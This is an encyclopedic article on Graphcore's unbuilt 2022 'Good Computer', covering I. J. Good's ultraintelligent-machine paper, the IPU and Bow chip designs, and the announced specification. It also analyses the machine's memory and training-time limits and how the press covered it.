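# Graphcore's Good Computer: the planned "ultra-intelligence" supercomputer of 2022

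## I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine and Graphcore before 2022

The Good Computer was a supercomputer for artificial intelligence that the British chip company Graphcore announced on 3 March 2022 and promised to deliver by 2024. Graphcore never built it, and the Japanese group SoftBank bought the company in 2024. Graphcore named the machine after Irving John "Jack" Good (1916–2009), a British statistician and wartime codebreaker who wrote a paper in the early 1960s about what he called an ultraintelligent machine. The company also adopted his term, spelling it "ultra-intelligence", though Good meant something much stronger by it.

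### The 1965 paper

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would do it better than people, and the machines it designed would presumably do it better still. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make".

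Good's first step, that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, is close to true by definition. He wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but gave no argument for it. He did not estimate how much better each machine would be than its designer, how long each generation would take, or how much it would cost. Progress would slow if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than the machines' ability to find them. Good also compared the machine with a single clever man, whereas large teams design computers.

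Good's "last invention" claim came with the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is odd because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, which would already have to be willing to tell them. Most of the paper is about memory, recall and meaning, and has little bearing on how anyone would secure that willingness. Yet Good wanted the machine built soon. His first sentence reads, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine."

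Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times the value of the economist John Maynard Keynes to the world, which an earlier writer had put at £100 billion or more. He was unsure whether the machine's value would be positive or negative, since the human race might become redundant. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, he estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain, and of a whole man, might cost a hundred billion dollars. He doubted that anyone would spend more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, about $280 million at the exchange rate of the time. The Good Computer's advertised price of about $120 million was lower, even without adjusting for sixty years of inflation.

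Good also answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no need to build a machine with a man's intelligence because the usual method of making brains is easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone able to build one could achieve ultraintelligence at double the cost. He gave no calculation to support the factor of two.

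Good's argument about hardware has held up better. He expected large computers to run at a billion pulses per second by about 1980, perhaps a million times faster than the brain. But the brain works in parallel, and by his figures the cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses. He concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units operating at once, and would most likely contain a very large artificial neural network, a mass of simple connected units whose connections change as the machine learns. To save wiring, the units might communicate through tiny radio transmitters and receivers. An ordinary computer alongside it would handle the more formal operations, and people would teach the machine much as they teach a child, by positive and negative reinforcement.

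Good allowed that ultraparallel working might not be essential, because neurons are unreliable and a machine made of reliable parts might need far fewer operations than the brain performs. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine by what it can do, not by its size. Toon and Knowles (2022), in *Graphcore announces roadmap to Ultra Intelligence AI Supercomputer*, used the term for a computer that would "surpass the parametric capacity of the brain", meaning it could hold models with more adjustable numbers than the brain has connections. A machine could meet that standard without meeting Good's.

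### Good's life, and Graphcore's account of it

Good took his doctorate in pure mathematics at Cambridge in 1941 and went straight to Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. He worked under Alan Turing on the German navy's Enigma cipher, and from 1943 under Max Newman on a teleprinter cipher, using the electronic machine Colossus. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) shows from declassified documents that he learned the Bayesian approach to statistics from Turing. This approach starts from a prior probability and revises it as evidence arrives. Good championed it for the rest of his career, at a time when most leading statisticians rejected it. After three years at Manchester University, he returned to secret government work until 1959, and from 1967 he was a professor at Virginia Tech.

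Toon and Knowles appended a short biography of Good to their announcement. Its outline is right, but several details need correcting.

Graphcore gave Good's birth name as Isadore Jacob Gudak. Cox (2013), in *Good, Irving John [Jack]*, the entry in the Oxford Dictionary of National Biography, spells it "Isidore" and lists the birth certificate among its sources. IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* and the obituary in The Guardian also use "Isidore". Zabell writes "Isadore", as Graphcore did, but "Isidore" has the better support.

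They also wrote that Good made the case for neural networks while a Fellow at Trinity College, Oxford. He held a research fellowship there from 1964 to 1967, and the published paper carries the Oxford address. But he based the paper on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, and he finished the first draft in April 1963, while he was at the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation.

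The largest overstatement concerns the fast Fourier transform, a quick method for breaking a signal into its frequencies. Toon and Knowles said that Good "developed the concept" in 1958. He did publish a fast method that year and was an important early contributor, but others reached the idea separately. In an interview with David Banks published in 1996, Good explained that the well-known version, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, is based on a different mathematical relationship, and that several people had anticipated it at least in part, going back to Carl Friedrich Gauss. Cooley and Tukey cited only Good's paper.

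He was just as modest about his work on the Manchester computer, telling Banks "I didn't do much on the electronic computer project", though he wrote about 90 pages of notes for it. Toon and Knowles said he helped to build the machine, which they called the world's first stored-program computer. Cox credits him with contributing to the design of the Manchester Mark 1, and calls it "one of the first" machines of its kind. A small prototype at Manchester ran a stored program in June 1948, before the full machine existed.

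Cox and The Guardian both report that Stanley Kubrick consulted Good on his film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and the Banks interview includes a photograph of Good at the studios during production. His contribution to HAL 9000, the film's talking computer, is less clear. Toon and Knowles credited him with helping to describe it, while the archivists at Virginia Tech say only that he "presumably" did. Arthur C. Clarke's novel names Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky when explaining how HAL's makers had grown its brain.

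Toon and Knowles also called Good the first person to describe a machine that would exceed the human brain, citing his 1965 paper. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" and eventually take control. He also finds that Good described the intelligence explosion in 1959, before he named it. Toon and Knowles likened Good's learning rule to backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, but the two are only loosely similar. In Good's scheme, a connection has a small random chance of becoming one step stronger after successful use, and one step weaker after long disuse. Backpropagation calculates how changing the strength of each connection would alter the error in the output, and so in which direction to adjust it. Good was right about the general picture of a large network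 that learns through many small changes. He told Banks that the Perceptron, an early neural network he had evaluated for IBM, had helped to provoke the paper.

### His later pessimism

Good's optimism about survival seems not to have lasted, though the evidence is a single document. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat reports that in 1998 Good wrote a third-person biographical note about himself for an award ceremony. In it Good quoted his opening sentence from 1965 and said he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

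Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat got his copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend of some thirty years. The IEEE Computer Society confirms the award, but not the remark. Barrat is careless with some details, giving Good's birth year as 1915 and placing the naval codebreakers in "Hut 18" instead of Hut 8. Still, he quotes the passage at length and says where he got it, and it fits what Good had published. Good had already raised the possibility of human redundancy in his 1965 paper, and Good (1970), *Some future social repercussions of computers*, stressed both the dangers and the promise of an ultraintelligent machine and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. The remark is probably genuine, but it comes from an unpublished note that reached the public only through Barrat. Toon and Knowles did not mention Good's worries about such machines.

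### Graphcore and its chip

Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles founded Graphcore in Bristol in 2016, Toon as chief executive and Knowles as chief technology officer. They had worked together at Icera, a Bristol maker of modem chips that Nvidia bought in 2011. Bosch's venture arm led Graphcore's first funding round, joined by investors including Samsung, Amadeus Capital Partners and Foundation Capital. Sequoia Capital, Microsoft and BMW's venture fund invested later. In December 2020, a $222 million round led by the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan valued the company at about $2.8 billion. That made it one of the most valuable start-ups hoping to take some of the AI market from Nvidia, though it was already making heavy losses.

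Graphcore's product was the Intelligence Processing Unit, or IPU. The second generation, introduced in 2020, has 1,472 cores on one chip. Each core runs its own program and has about 600 kilobytes of memory next to its arithmetic circuits. The memories total about 900 megabytes, a very large amount for a processor. A core can read and write only its own memory, and it receives any other data in messages from other cores.

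The chip therefore alternates between two phases. In the compute phase, every core works on the data it already holds. Once all the cores have finished, the exchange phase begins. The cores send one another the results they will need next, and the cycle repeats. This scheme, called bulk synchronous parallel, prevents a common kind of error in which one core changes a number while another is reading it. Because every core has to wait for the slowest one, the work has to be spread evenly.

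Graphcore's software, Poplar, spreads the calculation across the cores. A programmer describes the calculation as a graph of operations and the data that flow between them, usually through a standard tool such as PyTorch. Poplar then assigns each operation and piece of data to a particular core, and fixes in advance which core sends what to which in each exchange. The hardware therefore doesn't have to decide where to send data while the program runs, but the compiler has a lot of work to do beforehand. This arrangement suits calculations whose structure stays the same from one run to the next.

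A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip on which most AI models run, takes the opposite approach. It handles threads in groups (of 32 on Nvidia's chips) and works best when every thread in a group carries out the same instruction on different numbers. It keeps most of its data in separate memory chips beside the processor. The first version of Nvidia's A100, a contemporary of the second-generation IPU, had 40 gigabytes of this memory, more than forty times what the IPU held on the chip, but could read it at only about 1.6 terabytes per second. Graphcore quoted 47.5 terabytes per second for the IPU's internal memory. The IPU should therefore do well when a calculation is irregular and its data fit on the chip, and the GPU when the same large, regular operation runs over a lot of data. Large models were difficult for the IPU because its internal memory was small. A model with 175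 billion parameters, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, takes up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which would fill the internal memory of nearly 400 IPUs. Anyone using fewer had to keep part of the model in slower off-chip memory, which Graphcore called streaming memory.

*Dissecting the Graphcore IPU Architecture via Microbenchmarking* (2019), by Zhe Jia, Blake Tillman, Marco Maggioni and colleagues at the trading firm Citadel, reports independent tests of the first-generation chip. The researchers wrote small programs that each tested one operation, such as a memory read, a message between cores or a matrix multiplication, and compared the results with the chip's theoretical limits. The chip had 1,216 cores and about 300 megabytes of memory, and a core could read from its own memory in six clock cycles. Its theoretical peak was 31.1 trillion operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic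 and 124.5 trillion in mixed precision, which uses 16-bit numbers for much of the work. A single IPU clearly outperformed a single Nvidia V100 at matrix multiplication in 32-bit arithmetic, but the researchers found no clear winner in mixed precision, which most AI training used.

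## The machine announced in March 2022

On 3 March 2022, Graphcore announced Bow, a new IPU that it was already shipping, and the Good Computer, which would use the generation of chips after Bow. Bow had the same cores, internal memory and links to other chips as the IPU of 2020, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made it with a variant of the same 7-nanometre process. The only major change was a second, very thin layer of silicon that steadied the power supply. Graphcore described this layer as a first step towards the stacked chips of the Good Computer.

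### Bow and its second layer

When many transistors on a chip switch at once, the supply voltage sags, much as lights dim when an air conditioner starts. James points out in *Graphcore Shows More WoW at ISSCC* that the IPU makes this worse because all its cores begin each compute phase together.

*Method of Manufacturing a Computer Device* (Felix, 2021), a Graphcore patent application, explains the cause. Current reaches the cores through wiring that resists sudden changes, so when demand jumps, the voltage falls before the supply can respond. Capacitors, which store small amounts of charge, can fill the gap if they are close enough. The first IPU had about 10 microfarads of capacitance on the chip itself, several hundred more in capacitors around its edge, and some on the circuit board. The charge on the chip arrived fastest, but there was little of it. The working cores drew about 2.5 per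 cent of it each clock cycle, and the voltage could keep falling over several cycles. To allow for these drops, a designer has to run such a chip more slowly or at a higher voltage.

Graphcore's answer was to put a whole layer of capacitors against the processor. Felix and Patel (2022), in *Graphcore Announces World's First 3D Wafer On Wafer Hybrid Bond Processor*, describe how to make one:

1. The manufacturer forms the processors on one silicon wafer and the capacitors on another. The capacitors sit in deep trenches, like those in some memory chips.
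2. It bonds the two wafers face to face. Metal pads on each side join directly, without solder, in what Knowles called "a sort of cold weld".
3. It grinds the capacitor wafer down to about 10 microns, too thin to support itself. The processor wafer stays hundreds of microns thick and holds the pair together.
4. It etches holes through the thin layer and builds metal connections in them, so that power can pass through to the processors.
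5. It saws the bonded pair into chips.

The finished layer held about 750 microfarads, according to Soubrane (2023), in *Efficient AI Compute Platform*, a set of Graphcore slides.

AMD was instead placing individual memory chips on a wafer of processors at the time. Bonding whole wafers is quicker, and Patel estimates that it allows a hundred times as many vertical connections in the same area. But manufacturers can't set faulty chips aside first, so a bad chip on one wafer can spoil a good one on the other. Patel's solution is a design that can tolerate faults. The IPU already had some protection because it used only 23 of every 24 cores, according to Cutress's report of a talk by Knowles (*Hot Chips 2021 Live Blog*, 2021).

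With a steadier supply, the clock could run at 1.85 gigahertz instead of about 1.35. Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic rose from 250 teraflops (trillion operations per second) to 350. The Next Platform's *Graphcore Goes Full 3D With AI Chips* gives an average improvement of 36 per cent for real programs, across 19 of Graphcore's own tests. Work done per watt improved by up to 16 per cent. Sources disagree about the voltage. AIwire's *Graphcore Announces Wafer-on-Wafer IPU, 'Good' Computer* reports that Bow ran at a higher voltage than before, but Knowles told The Next Platform that it ran "faster and at lower voltage", which fits the energy savings better.

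Graphcore charged no more for Bow than for the older chip. It advertised a $149,995 system of 16 Bow chips that trained an image-recognition model in about 14 hours, a fifth of the time needed by a $299,000 Nvidia system with eight A100 chips. Patel thought the comparison was unfair because Graphcore had compared 16 large chips with eight of about the same size, chosen a small model that hid the IPU's shortage of fast memory, and picked an expensive version of the Nvidia system when a comparable machine from Supermicro cost about $125,000. He still expected Bow to be cheaper for many tasks.

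Bow's second layer contained no transistors. The Good Computer's specification called for a "3D wafer on wafer logic stack", which means computing circuits on more than one layer, and Graphcore had not yet shipped such a chip. The Decoder's *Graphcore unveils new AI chip and ultra intelligence computer* mentions the possibility of IPU cores on the second wafer. That would be considerably harder than adding capacitors, which give off little heat. A second layer of cores might give off as much heat as the first, from the same area, and would also need power.

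The schedule was also short. Graphcore filed its first patent application for the capacitor layer in December 2019, more than two years before Bow came out, and Bow's processor was almost unchanged from its predecessor. The Good Computer needed both a new processor and stacked logic within 22 to 34 months, depending on whether "by 2024" meant the start or the end of that year.

### The specification

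The written announcement gave totals for the machine but not the number of chips. Knowles said at the press briefing that it would have 8,192 IPUs "of a generation beyond the Bow processor". Graphcore (2022) repeated the number in slides for a talk at Argonne National Laboratory later that year. Dividing the totals by 8,192 shows what each chip would have had to provide.

| | Good Computer | Per chip | Bow |
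|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | over 10 exaflops | 1.2 petaflops | 0.35 petaflops |
| Memory | up to 4 petabytes | 488 gigabytes | 0.9 gigabytes on the chip, up to 64 off it |
| Memory bandwidth | over 10 petabytes per second | 1.2 terabytes per second | 65 terabytes per second on the chip, about 0.005 off it |
| Price | about $120 million | $14,600 | about $9,300 |

The prices per chip include a share of the rest of the system. Graphcore also promised support for models of 500 trillion parameters and said the machine would run its existing Poplar software.

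Each chip would have been about 3.5 times as fast as Bow. Earlier improvements were smaller. The second generation doubled the peak speed of the first, and Bow added 40 per cent. Two layers of cores like Bow's would have doubled the speed, and a better manufacturing process or design would have had to provide the remaining factor of about 1.75. But Graphcore described the 10 exaflops only as "AI floating point compute", without saying how many bits each number had. The Next Platform presumed 16-bit multiplication, as in Bow's rating. If Graphcore was counting 8-bit operations, which chips can usually perform twice as fast, each chip would have been only about 1.7 times as fast as Bow.

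Graphcore had already advertised a higher total speed. VentureBeat's *Graphcore's M2000 AI computer can achieve a petaflop of processing power* (2020) reports that customers would be able to connect up to 64,000 of the second-generation chips, for a total of 16 exaflops. The Good Computer was to reach 10 exaflops with about an eighth as many chips.

The Good Computer would also have been much cheaper for its speed. The largest Bow system, the Pod1024, had 1,024 chips and a peak of 358 petaflops. At The Next Platform's list price of $9.5 million, it cost about $26,500 per petaflop, more than twice the Good Computer's $12,000. The Next Platform guessed that a real buyer might get the Pod1024 for $7.5 million, or about $21,000 per petaflop.

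The Good Computer was also to have more memory relative to its speed, about 400 gigabytes per petaflop compared with at most 183 in the Pod1024. Memory on this scale is expensive, since each extra dollar per gigabyte adds $4 million to the cost of 4 petabytes. Graphcore called the $120 million price "configuration dependent" and the memory "up to" 4 petabytes, so the price may not have included the full amount of memory.

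Knowles presented the Good Computer as a product that Graphcore would sell to several customers. Design & Reuse's *Graphcore Supercharges IPU with Wafer-on-Wafer*, an extract from an EE Times article, describes it as a response to customer demand. Flaherty's *Graphcore boosts AI performance to exascale with wafer on wafer technology* quotes Toon as saying "We are already working full speed on this today". But Graphcore named no buyer, and its announcement invited interested companies to get in touch. VentureBeat's *Graphcore unveils next generation AI chips and plans for powerful supercomputer* took this to mean that the company had not yet secured the partners it needed, and doubted that the machine would ever exist as described. Customers may well have asked for something larger than a Pod1024, but there is no public sign that any had ordered a Good Computer.

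### Where the memory would go

Most of the 4 petabytes could not have been "on chip" memory, as The Next Platform described it. Each Bow chip had 900 megabytes of on-chip memory, so 8,192 of them would have had about 7.4 terabytes, and 4 petabytes is more than 500 times that. Memory already took up half the area of the second-generation chip, according to Cutress's notes. Stacking another layer or two might have added a gigabyte or so per chip, but reaching 4 petabytes would have required about 488 gigabytes per chip.

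The announced bandwidth of 10 petabytes per second also suggests that the memory was off-chip. Graphcore's *IPU Processors* gives 65.4 terabytes per second for Bow's internal memory, or about 536 petabytes per second for 8,192 chips. If the announced figure were for on-chip memory, the new machine would have had about a fiftieth of that bandwidth. For off-chip memory, the figure was very ambitious. Texas A&M HPRC, a university computing centre with Graphcore equipment, lists 20 gigabytes per second for the streaming memory that four Bow chips shared, or 5 per chip. Each of the Good Computer's chips would have had over 240 times as much. It could have read all 488 gigabytes of its memory in 0.4 seconds, whereas a Bow chip would have needed about 13 seconds to read its 64. This was by far the largest improvement in the specification, and Graphcore did not explain in the announcement how it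 would achieve it.

Most makers of AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, for fast off-chip memory. Knowles had argued against it in his 2021 talk. He said that 40 gigabytes of HBM tripled the cost of a processor, and that ordinary memory was fast enough to stream in a large model's parameters if the processor had plenty of its own memory.

Soubrane's slides, from November 2023, list the memory options for one large chip. Six stacks of HBM would provide 96 gigabytes at 3 terabytes per second. Sixteen packages of LPDDR5, a low-power memory common in phones, would provide 512 gigabytes at 0.8 terabytes per second, at a quarter of HBM's price per byte. LPDDR5 is the closer match to the Good Computer, though its bandwidth is about a third too low. In the binary units often used for memory, 512 gigabytes on each of 8,192 chips makes exactly 4 petabytes.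 That may be how Graphcore arrived at the figure, but it did not say which memory it planned to use.

### Eight bytes for each parameter

Four petabytes divided among 500 trillion parameters is 8 bytes each. That is more than enough to run a trained model, which would take up 1 petabyte at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter. The internal memory of 8,192 Bow chips could hold less than 1 per cent of the model at a time, so the rest would have to be stored off the chips and loaded as needed.

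Training takes more memory. For each parameter, the computer also calculates a gradient, which indicates how to adjust it, and the most common training methods keep two running averages based on past gradients. A standard arrangement uses 2 bytes for the parameter, 2 for the gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter and 4 for each average, or 16 bytes in all. At that rate, the Good Computer could have trained a model of at most 250 trillion parameters, half the advertised size. Cerebras, an American rival that makes wafer-sized chips, had allowed more space per parameter. In August 2021 it described a system with up to 2.4 petabytes of storage for 120 trillion parameters, or 20 bytes each.

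Eight bytes would be just enough if the parameter, the gradient and both averages took 2 bytes each and the precise copy were left out. Without that copy, however, many adjustments are so small compared with the parameter that 16-bit arithmetic rounds them away. The IPU could partly remedy this with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with the odds set so that the result is right on average. Small adjustments therefore still add up over many steps. Knowles had recommended it in 2021 as a way to avoid 32-bit data. So training at the full 500 trillion parameters was conceivable, but it would have filled all 4 petabytes and left no space there for the intermediate results that training also produces.

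Graphcore did not make clear whether the machine would be able to train models of that size. The announcement offered "support" for them, Knowles spoke of models the machine could host, and the Argonne slides referred to models people could develop with it. Such models would have been far beyond existing practice, at nearly 2,900 times the size of GPT-3. VentureBeat wrongly put the figure at 25 times.

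### The argument from the brain

The 500 trillion figure came from a comparison with the brain. A synapse, the junction through which one neuron signals to another, can grow stronger or weaker as an animal learns. A parameter in an artificial neural network often does something similar by setting how strongly one unit affects another. Toon and Knowles therefore counted synapses as parameters, and said the brain had about 100 billion neurons and more than 100 trillion parameters. The largest artificial networks of the time had about a trillion parameters. At the briefing, Knowles said that a machine two or three orders of magnitude larger would have an "information capacity" clearly greater than the brain's and would "therefore potentially unlock" ultra-intelligent AI.

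The number of synapses in the brain was uncertain. The announcement gave it as "more than 100 trillion", while Knowles spoke at the briefing of "hundreds of trillions" of synaptic weights. The Good Computer's planned capacity of 500 trillion parameters would have been five times the number of synapses if the brain has 100 trillion, but only equal to it if the brain has 500 trillion.

Equating parameters with synapses is also a rough approximation. A parameter is a number that changes only during training, whereas a synapse's strength varies over periods ranging from a fraction of a second to years, and a neuron does more than add up its inputs. There is no agreed number of parameters equivalent to one synapse, and the figure might be less than one or much higher.

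Even if the count and the exchange rate were right, they would show only how much the machine could store. Good's definition concerns what a machine can do, and a network of 500 trillion random numbers can do nothing useful. Soubrane's slides stated the claim more carefully: "Information capacity ultimately determines the potency of an AI, given sufficient training." Sufficient training is a large condition, and buying memory does not satisfy it. Cerebras had already compared the 120 trillion parameters of its 2021 system with the number of synapses in the brain. By Graphcore's lower count, that system also exceeded the brain's capacity, but this did not make it ultraintelligent in Good's sense.

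Graphcore could fairly cite Good in support of part of its reasoning, since he too had started from the number of neurons and synapses in the brain. But he used those numbers to guess what kind of machine might work, and had a separate test for whether it did.

In the announcement, Graphcore promised "the world's first ultra-intelligence AI computer", but Knowles told reporters that the company did not know exactly what ultra-intelligence would require, including how much computing power. The 10 exaflops were therefore not an estimate of the brain's computing power. According to The Next Platform, Toon linked that figure and the 8,192 chips to the size of the models the machine was supposed to hold.

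## Reactions in 2022 and the question of model size

Most journalists who covered the launch repeated the specification, and few asked whether anyone could train a model of 500 trillion parameters on such a machine. If the model used all its parameters for every word, training would take years even with very little data. In October 2022, Graphcore answered that future models would use only a small fraction of their parameters at a time.

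### The press and the analysts

Tom's Hardware's *Graphcore Bow IPU Introduces TSMC 3D Wafer-on-Wafer Processor* is typical of the coverage. The reporter took Graphcore's claims about Bow with "an unhealthy pinch of salt" but listed the Good Computer's specifications without comment, as did The Decoder. Karl Freund, an analyst writing in Forbes, assumed Graphcore already had buyers lined up. Future Timeline's *"Ultra-intelligence" computer planned for 2024* (2022) was a little warier, suggesting that Graphcore "may be overhyping its claims about intelligence". It still found the specifications impressive and predicted that a language model with a quadrillion parameters, twice the Good Computer's limit, could appear by the middle of the decade.

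Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis examined the plan most closely. It excited him, and he thought only supercomputers built on Fujitsu or Nvidia chips could rival its AI performance. But he doubted that thousands of IPUs would work together efficiently. Ideally, twice as many chips would finish the same job in half the time (strong scaling), or a job twice as large in the same time (weak scaling). In practice, the chips must stop to exchange data, and the links between them limit how fast they can do it.

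AIwire reported that Bow's ten links carried 320 gigabytes per second in total, which is about a two-hundredth of the speed at which the chip could read its own memory. A chip for the Good Computer, 3.5 times as fast as Bow, would have needed links totalling about 1.1 terabytes per second just to keep the same ratio of communication to calculation. Graphcore published no link speed for the planned chip.

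Knowles accepted the point at the press briefing. He expected richer, more graph-like models to put "constant pressure on inter-chip bandwidth", and said this was a factor in the design of the next generation. This was a statement of intent with little experience behind it, since the Good Computer was to have eight times as many chips as the largest Bow system, which was still in early access. In Graphcore's favour, programs in its own tests had sped up on Bow almost as much as the chip itself, even though the links between chips had not improved. Patel found this "pretty amazing".

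Patel's objections to Graphcore's price comparison with Nvidia were about Bow, but he also warned that Nvidia was about to replace the A100. To keep its lead even on small models, Nvidia needed only to match Bow's gains in speed and efficiency at the same cost, which he thought would be very easy. ServeTheHome's *Graphcore BOW IPU Launched* made the same point about timing. It also criticized Graphcore's figures for the total cost of ownership because they seemed to cover only the purchase price, leaving out power, networking, software and support. The Good Computer would have had to compete with whatever Nvidia was selling in 2024.

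VentureBeat asked whether anyone needed such a large machine. It gave the example of RETRO, a language model from Google-owned DeepMind that could beat models 25 times its size. RETRO looks up relevant passages in a separate collection of text, so it needs fewer parameters to store facts.

The most prominent coverage came in June 2022, when The Economist opened a briefing on foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) with the Good Computer. The briefing presented the machine as the next stage of a trend in which models had grown from 110 million parameters to over a trillion in four years. The magazine wrote that Graphcore wanted the computer to be Good's ultraintelligent machine, "or at least to be a big step in its direction".

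### Two faulty comparisons

The Economist also wrote that the Good Computer would be ten times faster than Frontier, the American machine that had just topped the Top500 list of supercomputers. The two speeds are for different kinds of arithmetic. The Top500 test uses 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations often need, and Frontier scored 1.1 exaflops on it. Graphcore's 10 exaflops were presumably for 16-bit numbers, which take far less circuitry to multiply. Frontier has about 37,600 AMD graphics chips, each with a 16-bit peak of 383 teraflops. Together they reach about 14 exaflops, so Frontier was probably the faster machine at 16-bit arithmetic.

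VentureBeat made the same mistake with a different figure for Frontier and got a ratio of "over four times". It also attributed Frontier to Intel, though Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it with AMD chips. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, avoided the mistake in *Import AI 287*, an issue of his newsletter. He explained that "AI floating point compute" was Graphcore's term for what everyone else called mixed precision, not the 64-bit arithmetic of typical supercomputers.

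Knowles had encouraged such comparisons by telling reporters that $120 million was "quite a lot less than many of today's supercomputers". The Economist put Frontier's cost at $600 million, or about $42 million per 16-bit exaflop, against $12 million for the Good Computer. Graphcore's machine would therefore still have been much cheaper for AI work if the company had delivered it at the advertised price, but Frontier's price also covered 64-bit arithmetic.

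VentureBeat's other error was to give the planned model size as 25 times that of GPT-3. The figure may have come from the RETRO comparison a few paragraphs later in the same article. Future Timeline correctly put the ratio at nearly 3,000. A model 25 times the size of GPT-3 would have about 4.4 trillion parameters, an ambitious but believable target in 2022, while the correct ratio makes the plan look far more speculative.

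### Little response to the name

AI safety writers had discussed Good's intelligence explosion for years, but they seem to have published almost nothing about a company naming a product after him. Clark, who worked at a laboratory founded on safety concerns, did not mention Good or ultra-intelligence in his item. He focused on who would control such machines and expected the future to "be ruled by the people that can wield" computing power on this scale. The name may have attracted little notice because Graphcore made chips and did not compete to train the largest models.

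The technology press reported more of what Graphcore had left out. Future Timeline quoted Good's condition about control. The Next Platform mentioned his later prediction of extinction and said the computer "may turn out to be used for good, evil, or both". In The Economist's briefing, Connor Leahy of the open-source group EleutherAI imagined an AI that builds a better AI, which then builds a better one still. This is Good's argument, though Leahy was not talking about Graphcore.

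### How long training would take

Later in 2022, Toon himself raised the question of training. In ZDNet's *The future of AI is a software story, says Graphcore's CEO*, he wondered whether a model with 100 trillion parameters would be as clever as a person, and asked, "do we actually know how to train it?" He was unsure that anyone knew how to give such a model the right information, or how to build it without making it very inefficient. He was much more cautious here than in the announcement he had signed in March, which promised an "ultra-intelligence" machine for models five times as large.

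Toon also told ZDNet that the computing needed for training grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. The usual estimate is:

training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model uses every parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the model afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to about six per parameter. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations. This agrees closely with the 3,640 petaflop-days that Graphcore later quoted (one petaflop-day is the work of a one-petaflop machine in a day). At 10 exaflops, the Good Computer would have needed less than nine hours.

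Training a model of 500 trillion parameters on the same 300 billion tokens would take 9 × 10^26 operations by this formula, or nearly three years at peak speed. No computer sustains its peak speed throughout training. Google reported using about 46 per cent of its hardware's peak to train PaLM, its largest language model of 2022. At the same percentage of peak, the Good Computer would need more than six years.

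Even then the model would have been trained on very little data for its size, with nearly 1,700 parameters for every token. On 29 March 2022, less than four weeks after the launch, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, usually called the Chinchilla paper. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find the combination that gave the best result for a given amount of computing. They found that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With about the same amount of computing, it outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on less than a quarter of the data.

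At 20 tokens per parameter, a model of 500 trillion parameters would need 10 quadrillion tokens, more than 30,000 times what GPT-3 was trained on. Training it would take 3 × 10^31 operations, or about 95,000 years on the Good Computer. This figure is rough because it extends the rule to a model 7,000 times the size of Chinchilla. The rule also describes the best use of a fixed amount of computing, and a model trained on less data may still be useful. But no plausible adjustment would make the training time practical.

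In a year at full speed, the Good Computer could have trained a model of about 1.6 trillion parameters on some 32 trillion tokens, following the Chinchilla ratio. At the standard 16 bytes per parameter, that model would have occupied about 26 terabytes, less than 1 per cent of the planned memory. For dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the machine would have had far too much memory for its speed.

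Graphcore announced its plan in early March, shortly before DeepMind published new research on model size. Researchers at OpenAI had advised in 2020 that most additional computing should go into larger models, and the industry had largely followed that advice. In 2021, after talking to OpenAI, Cerebras chief executive Andrew Feldman had said that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters.

### Memory instead of computing

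By October 2022, Graphcore had conceded on its blog that models "don't necessarily have to keep increasing in size" (Barlow, 2022). The post, *Preparing for the future of foundation models*, cited the Chinchilla result as evidence that smaller models trained on more text could do better. Barlow still described the Good Computer as "effectively custom-built" for the next generation of AI, because he expected models to become selective.

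The best-known form of conditional sparsity is the mixture-of-experts model. Some layers of such a model contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small network called a router chooses a few of them for each token. The computer has to store every expert because the router might choose any of them, but it calculates only with the chosen ones. The memory needed therefore grows with the total number of parameters, while the amount of computation grows with the number used for each token. Barlow concluded that models would "no longer be compute-limited" and would depend instead on having enough memory.

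This explains the Good Computer's proportions much better than the announcement did. Barlow reports that Knowles had called such techniques essential for brain-scale AI in a 2021 talk, so the explanation predates the Chinchilla paper. Most of the trillion-parameter models that Graphcore and The Economist took as their starting point also used these techniques. The largest well-known dense models, Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing and Google's PaLM, each had just over half a trillion parameters.

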